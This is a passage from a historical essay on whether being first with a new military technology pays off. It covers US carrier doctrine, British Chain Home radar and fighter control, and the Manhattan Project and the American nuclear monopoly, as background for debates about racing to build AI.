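5. When the last aircraft was down, the crews pushed all of them to the back of the deck, ready to take off one after another.

Suppose the last aircraft in the queue has enough fuel to wait thirty minutes. If each landing occupies the deck for three minutes, the ship can recover ten aircraft. If the barrier cuts that to one minute, the ship can recover thirty. The ship can also carry more aircraft, because those that don't fit in the hangar can stay on the open deck. By the end of the 1920s, Langley was operating around three dozen aircraft.

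Reeves's method needed a lot of practice. He and John Towers, Langley's second-in-command, divided the deck crew into teams with one job each and gave each team its own colour, such as green for the men who freed the hooks and purple for the fuelling party. American carriers still use this system, according to Naval Gazing (2025). Some veteran pilots thought the crowded deck dangerous, but the safety record turned out to be excellent. William Moffett, the head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, knowingly accepted a high rate of aircraft damage in peacetime. The US Navy took these risks in training, where crews could learn from accidents without leaving a fleet undefended.

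Two much larger carriers, Lexington and Saratoga, joined the fleet at the end of 1927, each with room for over 80 aircraft. In the annual exercise of January 1929, one side had to disable the Panama Canal and the other had to defend it. Reeves, by then a rear admiral, took Saratoga on a long detour with a single cruiser and launched before dawn, 140 miles from the canal. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* puts the strike at 70 aircraft, while a contemporary report in *Time* put it at 45. The strike surprised the defenders, and the umpires ruled that it had destroyed two sets of locks.

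Soon afterwards the defending battleships came upon Saratoga in fog, and the umpires ruled it sunk. Lexington, on the other side, had met battleships at 15 miles the day before and should have counted as sunk too. Admiral William Pratt, who commanded the attackers, thought the result was worth losing a carrier. The fleet's commander worried that carriers were in too much danger. Both had a point, because carriers of the 1920s could do serious damage only to stationary targets. Their bombs could not sink a battleship, and a torpedo attack on a ship with anti-aircraft guns was close to suicidal.

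### What a first strike was worth

By about 1940 better aircraft and heavier bombs had changed that, and a carrier could destroy another carrier in a few minutes. A simple example shows why the size and timing of a strike then mattered so much. Carriers A and B each launch one strike. Assume that the defenders stop ten aircraft of any strike, that one in ten of the rest scores a hit, and that three hits put a carrier out of action:

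hits = (aircraft in the strike − 10) ÷ 10

| What happens | Hits on A | Hits on B | Out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both send 60, and the strikes pass in the air | 5 | 5 | A and B |
| A's 60 arrive before B's 60 have taken off | 0 | 5 | B |
| A sends 60, B sends 30, and the strikes pass in the air | 2 | 5 | B |
| B's 30 arrive first, then A sends 60 | 2 | 5 | B |

Between equal carriers, the one that strikes first escapes untouched, and the other loses its deck and the aircraft on it. If the two strikes pass each other in the air, both carriers are ruined. Numbers also matter, because the defenders stop ten aircraft whatever the size of the strike. A's sixty aircraft score five hits and B's thirty score only two, so B's strike fails even when it arrives first. If A sent its sixty in two waves of thirty, it would score four hits instead of five, and B could launch its own aircraft between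 the waves.

The example assumes that A loses no aircraft to B's two hits and that the hit rate is always one in ten, though real rates varied widely. Still, it explains why Reeves cared so much about the deck. It concerns speed in battle, which a navy gets from scouting, training and a well-drilled deck crew. Entering service earlier gives neither carrier an advantage in the table.

### Japan's six months

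In April 1941 the Japanese navy combined its large carriers into a single force, while other navies still used theirs singly or in pairs. Two new ships brought the total to six by December, when the force sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor in two waves and sank or damaged all eight battleships there. Over the next four months the force, not always at full strength, attacked Rabaul, Darwin, Java and Ceylon without losing a carrier. Off Ceylon it sank HMS Hermes, the first ship designed from the start as a carrier.

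Jones (2026) acknowledges in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* that Japan had better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots than the United States at this stage. In the Coral Sea in May 1942, the Americans damaged one of the six carriers and killed many of another's airmen, so only four sailed for Midway in June. American codebreakers had learned of the plan, and three American carriers were waiting. Their squadrons lost touch with one another, and most of the torpedo bombers attacked without fighters and did not return. Dive-bombers then arrived while the Japanese hangars were full of fuelled and armed aircraft, and set three carriers on fire within minutes. The fourth was burning by the end of the day, and the Americans lost one carrier.

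Japan's loss seems to fit the second line of the table, but the Americans won through intelligence and luck more than method. They were less lucky that autumn around the island of Guadalcanal. A submarine sank the carrier Wasp in September, and Japanese aircraft wrecked Hornet near the Santa Cruz Islands in October. The US Navy had begun the war with seven carriers and now had three. Jones describes carriers in these battles working alone or in loose pairs, with clashing launch times and unreliable direction of the defending fighters. The captain of the damaged Enterprise wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine".

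After two decades of games and exercises, the Navy had thoroughly tested the use of one carrier but had hardly considered how to use four together. This was partly because treaties and budgets had left it too few carriers to practise using several at once. But van Tol also found no record of Newport studying the question in the 1930s, although doing so with models would have cost next to nothing. He calls this puzzling, since Reeves commanded the whole fleet in the middle of that decade.

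### Repairs, 1943–44

Individual officers began fixing these problems. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman drafted rules for keeping several carriers in one tight formation and co-ordinating their launches and landings. Nimitz asked for comments from across the Pacific and encouraged experiments. The Navy's headquarters did not circulate its analysis of the 1942 battles until March 1943, and that spring the Navy still had no definitive guidance on how to organise a group of carriers. Jones, who admires the outcome, concedes that the Navy as an organisation did not respond quickly.

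In mid-1943 the Pacific Fleet issued a common doctrine, PAC-10, which allowed any carrier to join any group without special training. By early 1944 the force under Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher had several carriers in each group, better radios, and combat information centres that gathered radar reports for the fighters. It also had enough aircraft that it no longer had to rely on one large strike. Fighters cleared the air at dawn, and strikes then followed steadily, giving the defenders no time to recover.

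Japan could not replace its trained pilots fast enough. In the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, its carrier aircraft had longer range than the American ones and struck first, with more than 300 aircraft flying in four raids. American fighters shot down most of them, and the raids did little damage to American ships. In the terms of the example, the defenders could now stop nearly every aircraft in a strike, so striking first gave almost no advantage.

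### Early start, practice and production

American shipyards contributed greatly to this. By the end of the war they had added 17 large carriers, 8 light carriers and 77 small escort carriers (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles 2011, *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*). The new ships and the new doctrine reached the Pacific in the same year, so nobody can fully separate their effects. In 1942, when the two sides had roughly equal numbers, the Americans won at Midway, came off worse at Santa Cruz, and lost carriers about as fast as they sank them in every battle but one. On that record, better methods alone seem unlikely to have carried them to Japan by 1945.

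British experience is better evidence of the value of practice. British carriers were well built, and in November 1940 aircraft from one of them put half of Italy's battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto, for the loss of two aircraft. In the Pacific the Royal Navy adopted American doctrine and needed about a year to get used to it. It also relied heavily on American aircraft and training. In a January 1945 attack on oil plants in Sumatra, 112 of the 124 British carrier aircraft were American-made, and American instructors had trained most of the pilots.

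The history of carriers still offers considerable support for the case for speed. The two navies that had accepted large air groups by the end of the 1920s were the only ones to fight battles between carriers. Germany launched a carrier in 1938 and Italy began converting a liner, but neither country finished its ship. Even American production depended on an early decision. Congress approved most of the first new large carriers in 1940, and the first entered service on the last day of 1942. If Congress had waited until Pearl Harbor, the first might not have arrived until 1944. The new ships also benefited from what crews had learned aboard Langley, Lexington and Saratoga.

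This supports the modest claim that being late is dangerous. It gives less help to the idea that the first to field a weapon keeps an edge, because the US Navy got its first carrier more than three years after Argus and suffered little for it. Once both sides used carriers in mass, the windows of advantage were these:

| | First fielding | Effective use | Rival's working copy or countermeasure | Window |
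|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, large carriers as one force | April 1941 | December 1941 | June 1942 | 6 months |
| United States, multi-carrier groups | 1943 | February 1944 | none before August 1945 | 18 months, to Japan's surrender |

Counting the Coral Sea, where the Americans turned back an invasion force, as the first working counter would cut Japan's window to five months.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that cost and organisational upheaval govern how fast a military innovation spreads, and he uses carriers as his example of one that is demanding in both respects. He finds that the ship spread much further than carrier warfare, the practice of using it as a mobile airfield. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports that after 1945 most states chose to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles,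 to side with the United States, or to give up competing at sea. In his theory, innovations that demand this much reorganisation give their first users a longer lead. *Book Review*, in the Yale Review of International Studies, objects that he defines success so strictly that France, with a capable carrier, appears to have failed. The objection is fair for the period since 1945, and a looser definition would make the American lead look smaller. It matters less for the Pacific war, where one or two carriers would not have kept a navy in the contest for long.

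Horowitz defines the first mover as the navy that first demonstrates an innovation's full potential, so Britain was not the first mover in carriers. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he warned that the United States could repeat the Royal Navy's experience by inventing AI and then seeing others organise themselves to use it better.

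## Radar, 1935–1943

With radar, Britain avoided the mistake Horowitz describes in the history of its aircraft carriers. Radar finds aircraft and ships by sending out radio waves and timing the echoes, and engineers in several countries were working on it by the mid-1930s. *How Britain was saved by radar*, a review of a radar history in Physics World, argues that it is futile to ask who invented radar and more useful to ask who made it into a weapon that mattered. In the summer of 1940 that was Britain, which had gone from a first test to a working national system in a little over five years. This is the best precedent for hurrying a technology into service.

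### The need for warning

In 1928 a committee of British scientific advisers decided that listening for engines was the only promising way to detect aircraft, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). But the sound did not carry far enough, and wind and traffic drowned it out. Bombers were also getting faster. In 1932 the RAF's planners estimated that bombers crossing the south coast would be over London in 20 to 25 minutes, according to Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day*. Fighters on alert needed seven minutes to take off and ten to climb, which left only three to eight minutes to find the bombers. Detecting the bombers 100 miles out to sea would add half an hour of warning if they flew at 200 miles an hour.

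Late in 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee under Henry Tizard, a chemist who ran Imperial College in London, to find out whether recent science could improve air defence. The ministry also asked Robert Watson-Watt, the head of radio research at the National Physical Laboratory, about a radio "death ray". He replied that such a ray would not work but that radio might detect an aircraft. Hugh Dowding, who was in charge of the RAF's research, wanted proof before he funded the work. On 26 February 1935 a bomber flew near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, and a receiver in a van picked up the waves it reflected. The test detected the aircraft but did not measure its distance.

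### How an echo gives a distance

To measure distance, a radar sends out a short, powerful pulse and then falls silent while its receiver waits for the echo. Radio waves travel 186,000 miles a second, so each mile of distance adds about 10.7 microseconds (millionths of a second) for the journey out and back:

distance in miles = delay in microseconds ÷ 10.7

A radar echo that returns after 200 microseconds comes from an aircraft about 19 miles away. Operators timed the echo using a spot of light on a cathode-ray tube, the type of screen used in early televisions. The spot started across the screen as the pulse left, and the echo made a notch in its path. The operator read the distance from the position of the notch. The transmitter's silence between pulses mattered because the echo had only about one part in a billion billion of the energy sent out, according to Watson-Watt (1945) in *British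 Radar in WW2*.

Direction is harder to measure, and it depends on the wavelength. An aerial forms a narrow beam only if it is several wavelengths across. As a rough rule:

beam width in degrees = 60 × wavelength ÷ width of aerial

| Equipment | Wavelength | Aerial needed for a 12-degree beam |
|---|---|---|
| First British coastal stations | about 12 metres | 60 metres across |
| Coastal stations added from late 1939 | 1.5 metres | 7.5 metres |
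| Airborne sets from 1941 | about 10 centimetres | 50 centimetres |

An aerial 60 metres across was too big to turn to sweep the sky. Long waves also make low aircraft hard to detect, because waves reflected off the sea nearly cancel those that arrive directly. For an aircraft near the surface, the strength of the echo rises with the square of (aerial height × flying height ÷ wavelength). If nothing else changes, cutting the wavelength from 12 metres to 1.5 makes the echo 64 times as strong, so an aircraft flying at an eighth of the height would give as strong an echo as before.

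### The third-best set

Watson-Watt chose the long waves anyway, because existing parts could generate enough power at those wavelengths. His later slogan was to give the forces the third-best set to go on with, because "the second best comes too late, the best never comes" (quoted in International Churchill Society, 2022). He admitted that he had not followed this principle consciously at the time. In a 1945 article, he wrote that officials would have rejected the equipment for its low efficiency in almost any other circumstances.

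The work went quickly. The Treasury allowed £12,300 for the first year, and the team moved to a disused airfield at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, on 13 May 1935. A photograph of the screen shows echoes with distances on 24 July, although Lynch dates the first demonstration of pulses to September. On 24 July the operators followed a test aircraft out to 34 miles and noticed three others that nobody had told them about. From the echoes alone they judged that one of the three had left the formation, and the test pilot confirmed it when he landed. By the end of July they had detected aircraft at 39 miles.

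Watson-Watt proposed building one full-scale station, then a group covering the Thames Estuary if that worked, and then a chain along the south and east coasts, according to Penley's *Early Radar History*. The first station of the chain, which the RAF called Chain Home, was working at Bawdsey in Suffolk by August 1936. Five stations were ready by 1938, and the RAF ran them continuously during the Munich crisis that September. After Munich, the Air Ministry brought the chain's completion date forward to April 1939. BT's *War Diary Volume 1* records that in September 1939 Post Office engineers were preparing telephone equipment for 23 stations.

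The third-best set had fixed aerials, on masts up to 350 feet high, that lit a wide stretch of sky instead of sending out a beam the crew could turn. The stations covered only the sea approaches, and low-flying aircraft could come close to the coast before an operator noticed them. Distance readings were accurate to within a mile or two. Watson-Watt put the error in direction at about two degrees, which is three and a half miles at a range of 100 miles. The Air Ministry's historians, who had less reason to favour the design, wrote that a single station could easily place an aircraft as much as 20 miles from its true position.

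Watson-Watt was right to accept a poor design so that building and practice could start in peacetime. The shorter-wave coastal stations, called Chain Home Low, came into service only in the first winter of the war, and the first set on centimetre waves did not fly until February 1941. Waiting for Chain Home Low would have left the RAF only a few months to learn its system before the Battle of Britain, and waiting for centimetre waves would have left it with no radar in the battle. Though he moved quickly, he tried out each stage before going on to the next.

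### Practising without radar

The RAF did not wait for the chain before working out how to use it. On 13 July 1936, Tizard asked the Air Staff for trials to find out how quickly fighters could intercept a bomber if they learned its approximate position ten minutes before it reached the coast. The trials began at Biggin Hill, an airfield in Kent, on 5 August, the month in which the first station started work. Campbell, in *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'*, traces how they went:

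- At first the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height, and the fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs.
- The bombers then changed course at will. Controllers had to keep working out new headings, and some interceptions failed.
- By April 1937 the bombers were also changing height and speed, and in 85 per cent of 20 trials the controllers steered the fighters to within three miles.

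Three miles was usually close enough for a pilot to see a bomber in daylight. None of this had involved radar, because the trials had no station available until after April 1937.

The officers considered using a machine to calculate the headings but decided that judging them by eye, with practice, worked better. Tizard suggested that the fighter steer at the same angle to the line between the two aircraft as the bomber does. If both fly at the same speed, they cover the same distance to the point where they meet, so their courses and that line form a triangle with two equal sides. The rule also works for a faster fighter, which reaches the meeting point early.

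Campbell is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the officer who organised the trials for the Air Ministry, and she wants to give him more of the credit that usually goes to Dowding. Dowding took over the RAF's Fighter Command in July 1936. The two men's quarrels over who controlled the experiments do not affect the results. An RAF history she quotes attributes the success to the freedom of squadron and sector officers to sort out problems among themselves.

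Reporting the radar plots proved harder than steering the fighters. The first demonstration for air defence, in 1936, was "almost disastrous", according to a lecture summary in IET Archives' *80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015). The staff had tried to send the results through an elaborate apparatus, but it was so unreliable that they soon switched to the telephone, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group at Bawdsey to work on the whole reporting chain, and an exercise with three stations that year went well enough to secure the future of the chain.

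The group's main invention was the filter room, where staff compared the reports of several stations before anyone acted on them. The comparison made up for much of what the third-best set lacked. Each station measured distance well but direction badly, so the staff ignored the directions where they could. They drew an arc on the map at the measured distance from each of two stations and located the aircraft where the arcs crossed, to within a few miles.

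The method works easily for one raid. With three raids, two stations produce three arcs each. These can cross at nine points, but only three of the points have aircraft at them. The staff had to use direction, height and earlier tracks to eliminate the other six. Success depended on training. In the trials, airmen who had practised two or three hours a day for six months were better radar operators than the scientists. The filter room moved to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, outside London, and took control on 8 November 1938, almost ten months before the war.

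### A raid on 15 August 1940

Just after noon that day, operators on the Scottish coast noticed an echo more than 90 miles out over the North Sea. They estimated that it came from twenty or more aircraft and telephoned the distance, direction and height to Bentley Priory. In the filter room, plotters marked each station's report with counters on a map table. An officer decided which counters belonged to the same raid, checked them against known British flights and gave the raid a number and a track. Members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force did much of this work.

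A teller read the track over the telephone to several operations rooms at the same time. Staff at Fighter Command watched the whole country, while those at 13 Group, which defended northern England and southern Scotland, chose which squadrons to send. Each group was divided into sectors, whose staff ordered the fighters into the air and steered them by radio with the methods from Biggin Hill.

At about 12.45 Spitfires of 72 Squadron met the Germans some 30 miles off the Farne Islands. The radar operators had by then raised their estimate to thirty aircraft, but the pilots found about a hundred. They attacked anyway, and other squadrons joined in as the bombers neared the coast. Inland, the radar was no help, so volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked raids with binoculars or by ear. The German force lost about fifteen aircraft and the British lost none. The Luftwaffe made no further large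 daylight attacks from Norway.

The system worked less smoothly in the south. The same day, operators there saw a blur of echoes that could have been a fault or an enormous force, and they passed the signals on to be safe. During the big raids of late August, disappointingly few squadrons met the Germans before the bombs fell. The squadrons had little practice against several simultaneous raids inland, and their leaders seldom radioed what they could see when combat was about to start. Scientists stationed at Fighter Command, who had been analysing almost every failed daylight interception since October 1939, studied the overload that summer and recommended splitting the filtering among the groups, which the RAF later did.

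They also found faults in how staff were chosen. The first filterers were non-commissioned wireless operators, who lacked the rank to argue with the stations. The RAF then commissioned filterers, but its selection centre thought stockbrokers would be most suitable, and they were able but unsuited to the work. Counting aircraft also remained difficult. Watson-Watt claimed that the best operators could estimate formations of up to 150 to within 10 percent, but the Air Ministry's historians thought the problem was never satisfactorily solved, and the case of the hundred aircraft off the Farne Islands supports their view.

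### How much of the gain came from radar

Lancaster University repeats an estimate that radar raised the chance of intercepting an enemy aircraft tenfold and that the scientists' work on procedures doubled it again. The university gives no calculation for either number, and the split is misleading if it suggests that the device itself accounted for most of the improvement. Pilots could not use a radar plot until people had filtered it, passed it on and turned it into a heading, so the tenfold gain already includes much of the effect of organisation. The trials at Biggin Hill come closer to separating the effects of radar and organisation. They showed that controllers could bring fighters close to a bomber if they knew its rough position, which radar supplied.

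A second estimate, from Radar Pages, is that radar multiplied the effective strength of the fighters by at least three because it ended the need for constant patrols. Without warning, Fighter Command would have had to keep fighters in the air all day. If a squadron can patrol for only one hour in every three, because it has to fly home, refuel and rest, then keeping one squadron on patrol takes three. Dowding wrote afterwards that no other means could have provided the warnings (quoted in WW2 Today's *'Enemy Sighted'*). He was defending his own system, but he had no obvious substitute for it.

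Radar did not win the battle by itself. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* lists the idea that it was pivotal as one of three popular myths. The Germans helped by giving up their attacks on the radar stations and airfields. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, Göring, who commanded the Luftwaffe, did not grasp how much the British relied on the stations. Still, a year's delay would have been very dangerous. If Watson-Watt had begun a year later and kept the same pace, the chain might have been only as far along in September 1940, when the battle was largely over, as it actually was in September 1939.

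### Germany's better sets

In 1939 Germany had some of the best radar designs in the world. Its Freya set was mobile, had a rotating aerial and used a wavelength of about 2.4 metres. But Germany's leaders were preparing for short offensive campaigns and saw less need for a national warning system than Britain did, so the armed forces had only about eight Freyas working when the war began. This difference in aims seems more important than the one described in a column in Engineering News (2016), between a German search for the best and a British willingness to accept good enough. Germany also had no counterpart to the scientists at Fighter Command who studied how people used the equipment.

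The Germans nonetheless won the first notable air battle in which radar gave warning. On 18 December 1939, 22 British Wellington bombers flew in clear weather towards the German naval base at Wilhelmshaven, on the Heligoland Bight. A Freya radar crew on the coast detected them about 70 miles away. But the crew had no established link to the fighter units, whose officers doubted that the British would come on such a fine day, so the fighters took off late. Most caught the bombers only after the raid had passed over the base. The British still lost 12 of the 22, because the Wellingtons' fuel tanks caught fire easily and their guns could not cover attacks from the side.

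The RAF's bombers turned to attacking mainly at night within four months. The Germans made the same change in September 1940, when daylight raids on Britain had become too expensive. By the three-date test, the windows were short:

| | First fielding | Effective use | Rival's countermeasure | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, daylight warning on the North Sea coast | by September 1939 | December 1939 | April 1940, night bombing | 4 months |
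| Britain, daylight fighter control | September 1938 | July 1940 | September 1940, night bombing | 2 months |

If the scattered British interceptions of the first winter count as effective use, the second window lengthens to about eleven months. Even the shorter window included the period when Germany was trying to win control of the air for an invasion.

Guiding a pilot to within three miles of a bomber was no use at night. Tizard and Watson-Watt had foreseen this in 1936, but the RAF gave priority to daylight defence. In the winter of 1940–41 it added inland stations that showed the controller a map-like picture, and a small radar in the fighter for the last few miles. British night fighters claimed three aircraft in January 1941 and 96 in May, after which most of the German bombers left for the attack on the Soviet Union. Germany also built a night system, a belt of areas in each of which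 a ground controller guided one fighter at a time. From May 1942, British bombers swamped it by flying through in a dense stream. Over Hamburg in July 1943, they also dropped strips of foil that filled the radar screens with false echoes. They lost 12 of 791 aircraft on the first night.

Both sides had known about the foil for some time but held it back, each fearing that the other would copy it. British commanders also argued over whether to fly sets with the new centimetre-wave valve over Germany, since the valve would survive a crash. They went ahead at the end of January 1943, and within days the Germans recovered a set from a bomber shot down near Rotterdam.

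The war against submarines is better evidence that a force can stay ahead by renewing its equipment. In 1942 British aircraft with 1.5-metre radar began to surprise German submarines on the surface at night. That autumn the Germans fitted receivers that detected the radar in time for the submarines to dive. The British had expected this, and from March 1943 they introduced centimetre-wave sets that the receivers could not detect. Watson-Watt credits between 50 and 100 of these sets, together with radar on the escort ships, with ending the submarine threat by the end of June. He leaves out codebreaking and the long-range aircraft that closed the mid-Atlantic gap in air cover. The British lost their advantage for about half a year between the German receiver and the new set, but they had started work on the replacement before they needed it.

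### Barking Creek, Opana and Savo Island

Even Fighter Command's system failed badly at its first alarm, in an incident pilots called the Battle of Barking Creek. Early on 6 September 1939, three days into the war, a false report of aircraft over the Essex coast sent Hurricane fighters into the air. Controllers took the Hurricanes for enemies, perhaps because a radar station had mistaken echoes from behind it for echoes from the sea. They sent up more fighters, which produced more plots. Spitfires then shot down two of the Hurricanes and killed a pilot, Montague Hulton-Harrop.

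The RAF had known for two years that it could mistake its own aircraft for hostile ones. Campbell writes that telling them apart was on everyone's mind during the exercises of 1937. The remedy was a small device in each British aircraft that answered a radar pulse with a stronger, coded one, but very few aircraft carried it in September 1939. The RAF then had ten quiet months to fit more. The problem has lasted, and in 2003 American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft that the system's computers had misidentified.

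On 7 December 1941 the American army had a good mobile radar at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii. Its two operators, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were due to switch it off at 7 a.m. but kept it running for practice. At 7.02 they saw the largest echo they had ever seen, more than 130 miles to the north, and telephoned the information centre. Nearly everyone there had gone to breakfast. Kermit Tyler, a lieutenant on his second shift, knew that American bombers were due from California and told the operators not to worry. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor began about 50 minutes later.

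The army had copied parts of the British system, including the plotting table, but the centre still lacked a full staff and officers from the other services who could identify a flight. A better guess by Tyler would have meant the ships' gun crews were ready, but he could have done little else because the army's fighters were on four hours' notice to fly.

Eight months later, on the night of 8–9 August 1942, the US Navy lost a battle to a force without radar. Allied cruisers were guarding the landings on Guadalcanal. Two American destroyers watched the approaches to nearby Savo Island with radar, and commanders relied on them too much. The radar worked on a fairly long wavelength, and echoes from the surrounding islands cluttered the screens. Seven Japanese cruisers and a destroyer slipped past one of the two in the dark, sank four Allied heavy cruisers and killed more than 1,000 men. Several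 ships had noticed unknown aircraft overhead, but nobody had put those reports together and drawn the right conclusion.

Better radar did not solve this problem by itself. In October, off Cape Esperance, the cruiser Helena used a new centimetre-wave set to detect a Japanese force, but the American admiral, whose flagship did not have the new set, did not hear of it for about a quarter of an hour. On most ships the radar operator, the lookouts and the radio room each had some of the information, and the captain had to put it together in his head on a dark bridge during a battle.

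In November 1942 Nimitz ordered the ships of the Pacific Fleet to set up what became the combat information centre, a room where sailors plotted reports from radar, lookouts, sonar and other ships on one chart beside the ship's own course. An officer called the evaluator decided what each contact was likely to be. His team then told the bridge the enemy's position and course, and gave the guns and torpedo tubes their targets. With a few dozen people, the centre did the work of Fighter Command's filter room and operations rooms. It was also why the carriers of 1944 could direct their fighters so well.

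Crews needed months of practice with radar, and many ships had to make room for it in cabins and storerooms. On the night of 6 August 1943, almost a year after Savo Island, six American destroyers tracked four Japanese destroyers by radar in Vella Gulf, in the Solomon Islands, and fired torpedoes before the Japanese saw them. They sank three and lost none. The Americans had shorter-wave radar and more dependable torpedoes than their ships had the year before, and their commander had rehearsed the plan with his captains.

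## The atomic bomb, 1939–1949

Advocates of racing on AI cite the atomic bomb more than any other weapon. Some expect advanced AI to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The American monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949 is perhaps the closest any country has come to such an advantage. The Americans also hurried to build the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first.

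### The fear of a German bomb

Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few pounds of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily, could make a bomb. They argued that if Germany was working on a bomb, the only effective reply was to threaten Germany with one too, as ANS's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* recounts. They also wrote in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* itself that the idea might not yet have occurred to anyone in Germany, and urged secrecy for that reason.

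A British committee code-named MAUD took up their work and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, received a draft days after a disappointing report from American scientists. OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a US Energy Department history, ranks the British report as the most influential study of whether a bomb could work. That November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that such explosives might dominate warfare within a few years.

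American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). The physicist Arthur Compton warned Vannevar Bush in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work. He reasonably assumed that German physicists were as able as his own, but he also wanted more money and urgency for his laboratory.

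At about the same time, the Germans decided against a full-scale effort. They understood the physics but judged that a bomb would take more industry than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed during the war. They continued small-scale reactor research. Nearly all American spending on the bomb therefore came after Germany had dropped out.

The Allies learned this slowly. British intelligence had a spy in Germany, the Austrian chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, because they could easily trace its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he would not treat this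 as final until someone had explained away reports that Germany had enough raw material. This standard was almost impossible to meet, since no spy can prove that a secret project doesn't exist.

Other officials were changing their minds. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November a scientific mission following the Allied armies captured German papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Wellerstein notes that Goudsmit was less sure at the time, and Groves seems not to have been convinced until the following spring.

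By then the project, which had begun as a deterrent against Germany, was becoming a way to attack Japan, which had only a small nuclear research effort of its own. Bush had told President Franklin Roosevelt in June 1943 that their emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. Wellerstein suspects that uncertainty about Germany was convenient for Groves, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything.

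### Four years and $1.9 billion

The MAUD committee had estimated that a plant to separate uranium-235 would cost about £5 million, or some $20 million. By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion, although this covered several plants, reactors and laboratories as well as the bombs. Groves took charge in September 1942. To save time, he paid for several approaches at once, building factories for three methods of separating uranium before anyone knew which would work on a large scale, and reactors in Washington state to make plutonium, the other possible explosive.

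The duplication proved useful in the summer of 1944. Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, found that their plutonium would go off too early in the simple design they had planned, which fired one piece of metal into another. They reorganised the laboratory around a harder design, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and tested it in the desert on 16 July 1945. The Americans dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. They had not tested it, because they trusted the simpler design and had no uranium-235 to spare. They dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The two bombs had killed more than 100,000 people by the end of the year.

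The scientists did check whether a bomb might set the atmosphere alight. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942, and Hans Bethe's calculations persuaded his colleagues that it could not happen. They took less care with their own safety. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy metal bricks around a plutonium core, to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction, when he dropped one onto it. He died of radiation sickness 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same core when the screwdriver he was using to keep the gap open slipped. He died nine days later. Los Alamos then moved such experiments to remote control.

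Japan had announced its surrender before either accident, so neither man was working to a wartime deadline, but the habits that the war had excused continued.

### Japan's surrender

Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to ending the war, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, between the two attacks. The traditional view, which Stimson defended in 1947 and the historian Sadao Asada later supported with Japanese records, is that the bombs were the main cause of Japan's surrender. Emperor Hirohito mentioned a new and cruel bomb when he announced the surrender on 15 August. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* (2005) gives more weight to the Soviet attack. Japan's leaders had hoped Moscow would help them negotiate better terms, and their inner war council did not meet to discuss surrender until the morning of the Soviet invasion. When Hirohito addressed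 his soldiers on 17 August, he cited the Soviet entry into the war but did not mention the bomb.

A third position is that Japan was already beaten. The US Strategic Bombing Survey judged in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 without the bomb, the Soviet attack or an invasion. Critics object that the Survey's own interviews with Japanese leaders do not support this. The bomb and the Soviet attack came so close together that the evidence cannot fully separate their effects. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, privately called both gifts from heaven because they gave the government a reason to end the war.

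The bombs probably brought Japan's surrender forward by weeks or perhaps months. That benefit came from having the weapon, not from getting it before a rival, since Japan was nowhere near building one.

### Four years of monopoly

The American lead over the Soviet Union is a better test of the value of being first, though that lead was smaller than it looked. The table lists the totals in Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* and the higher totals in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, alongside forecasts the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made in those years.

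| Year | US warheads (Avey) | US warheads (Gartner) | CIA forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | unchanged on 24 August |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the CIA had last repeated its forecast.

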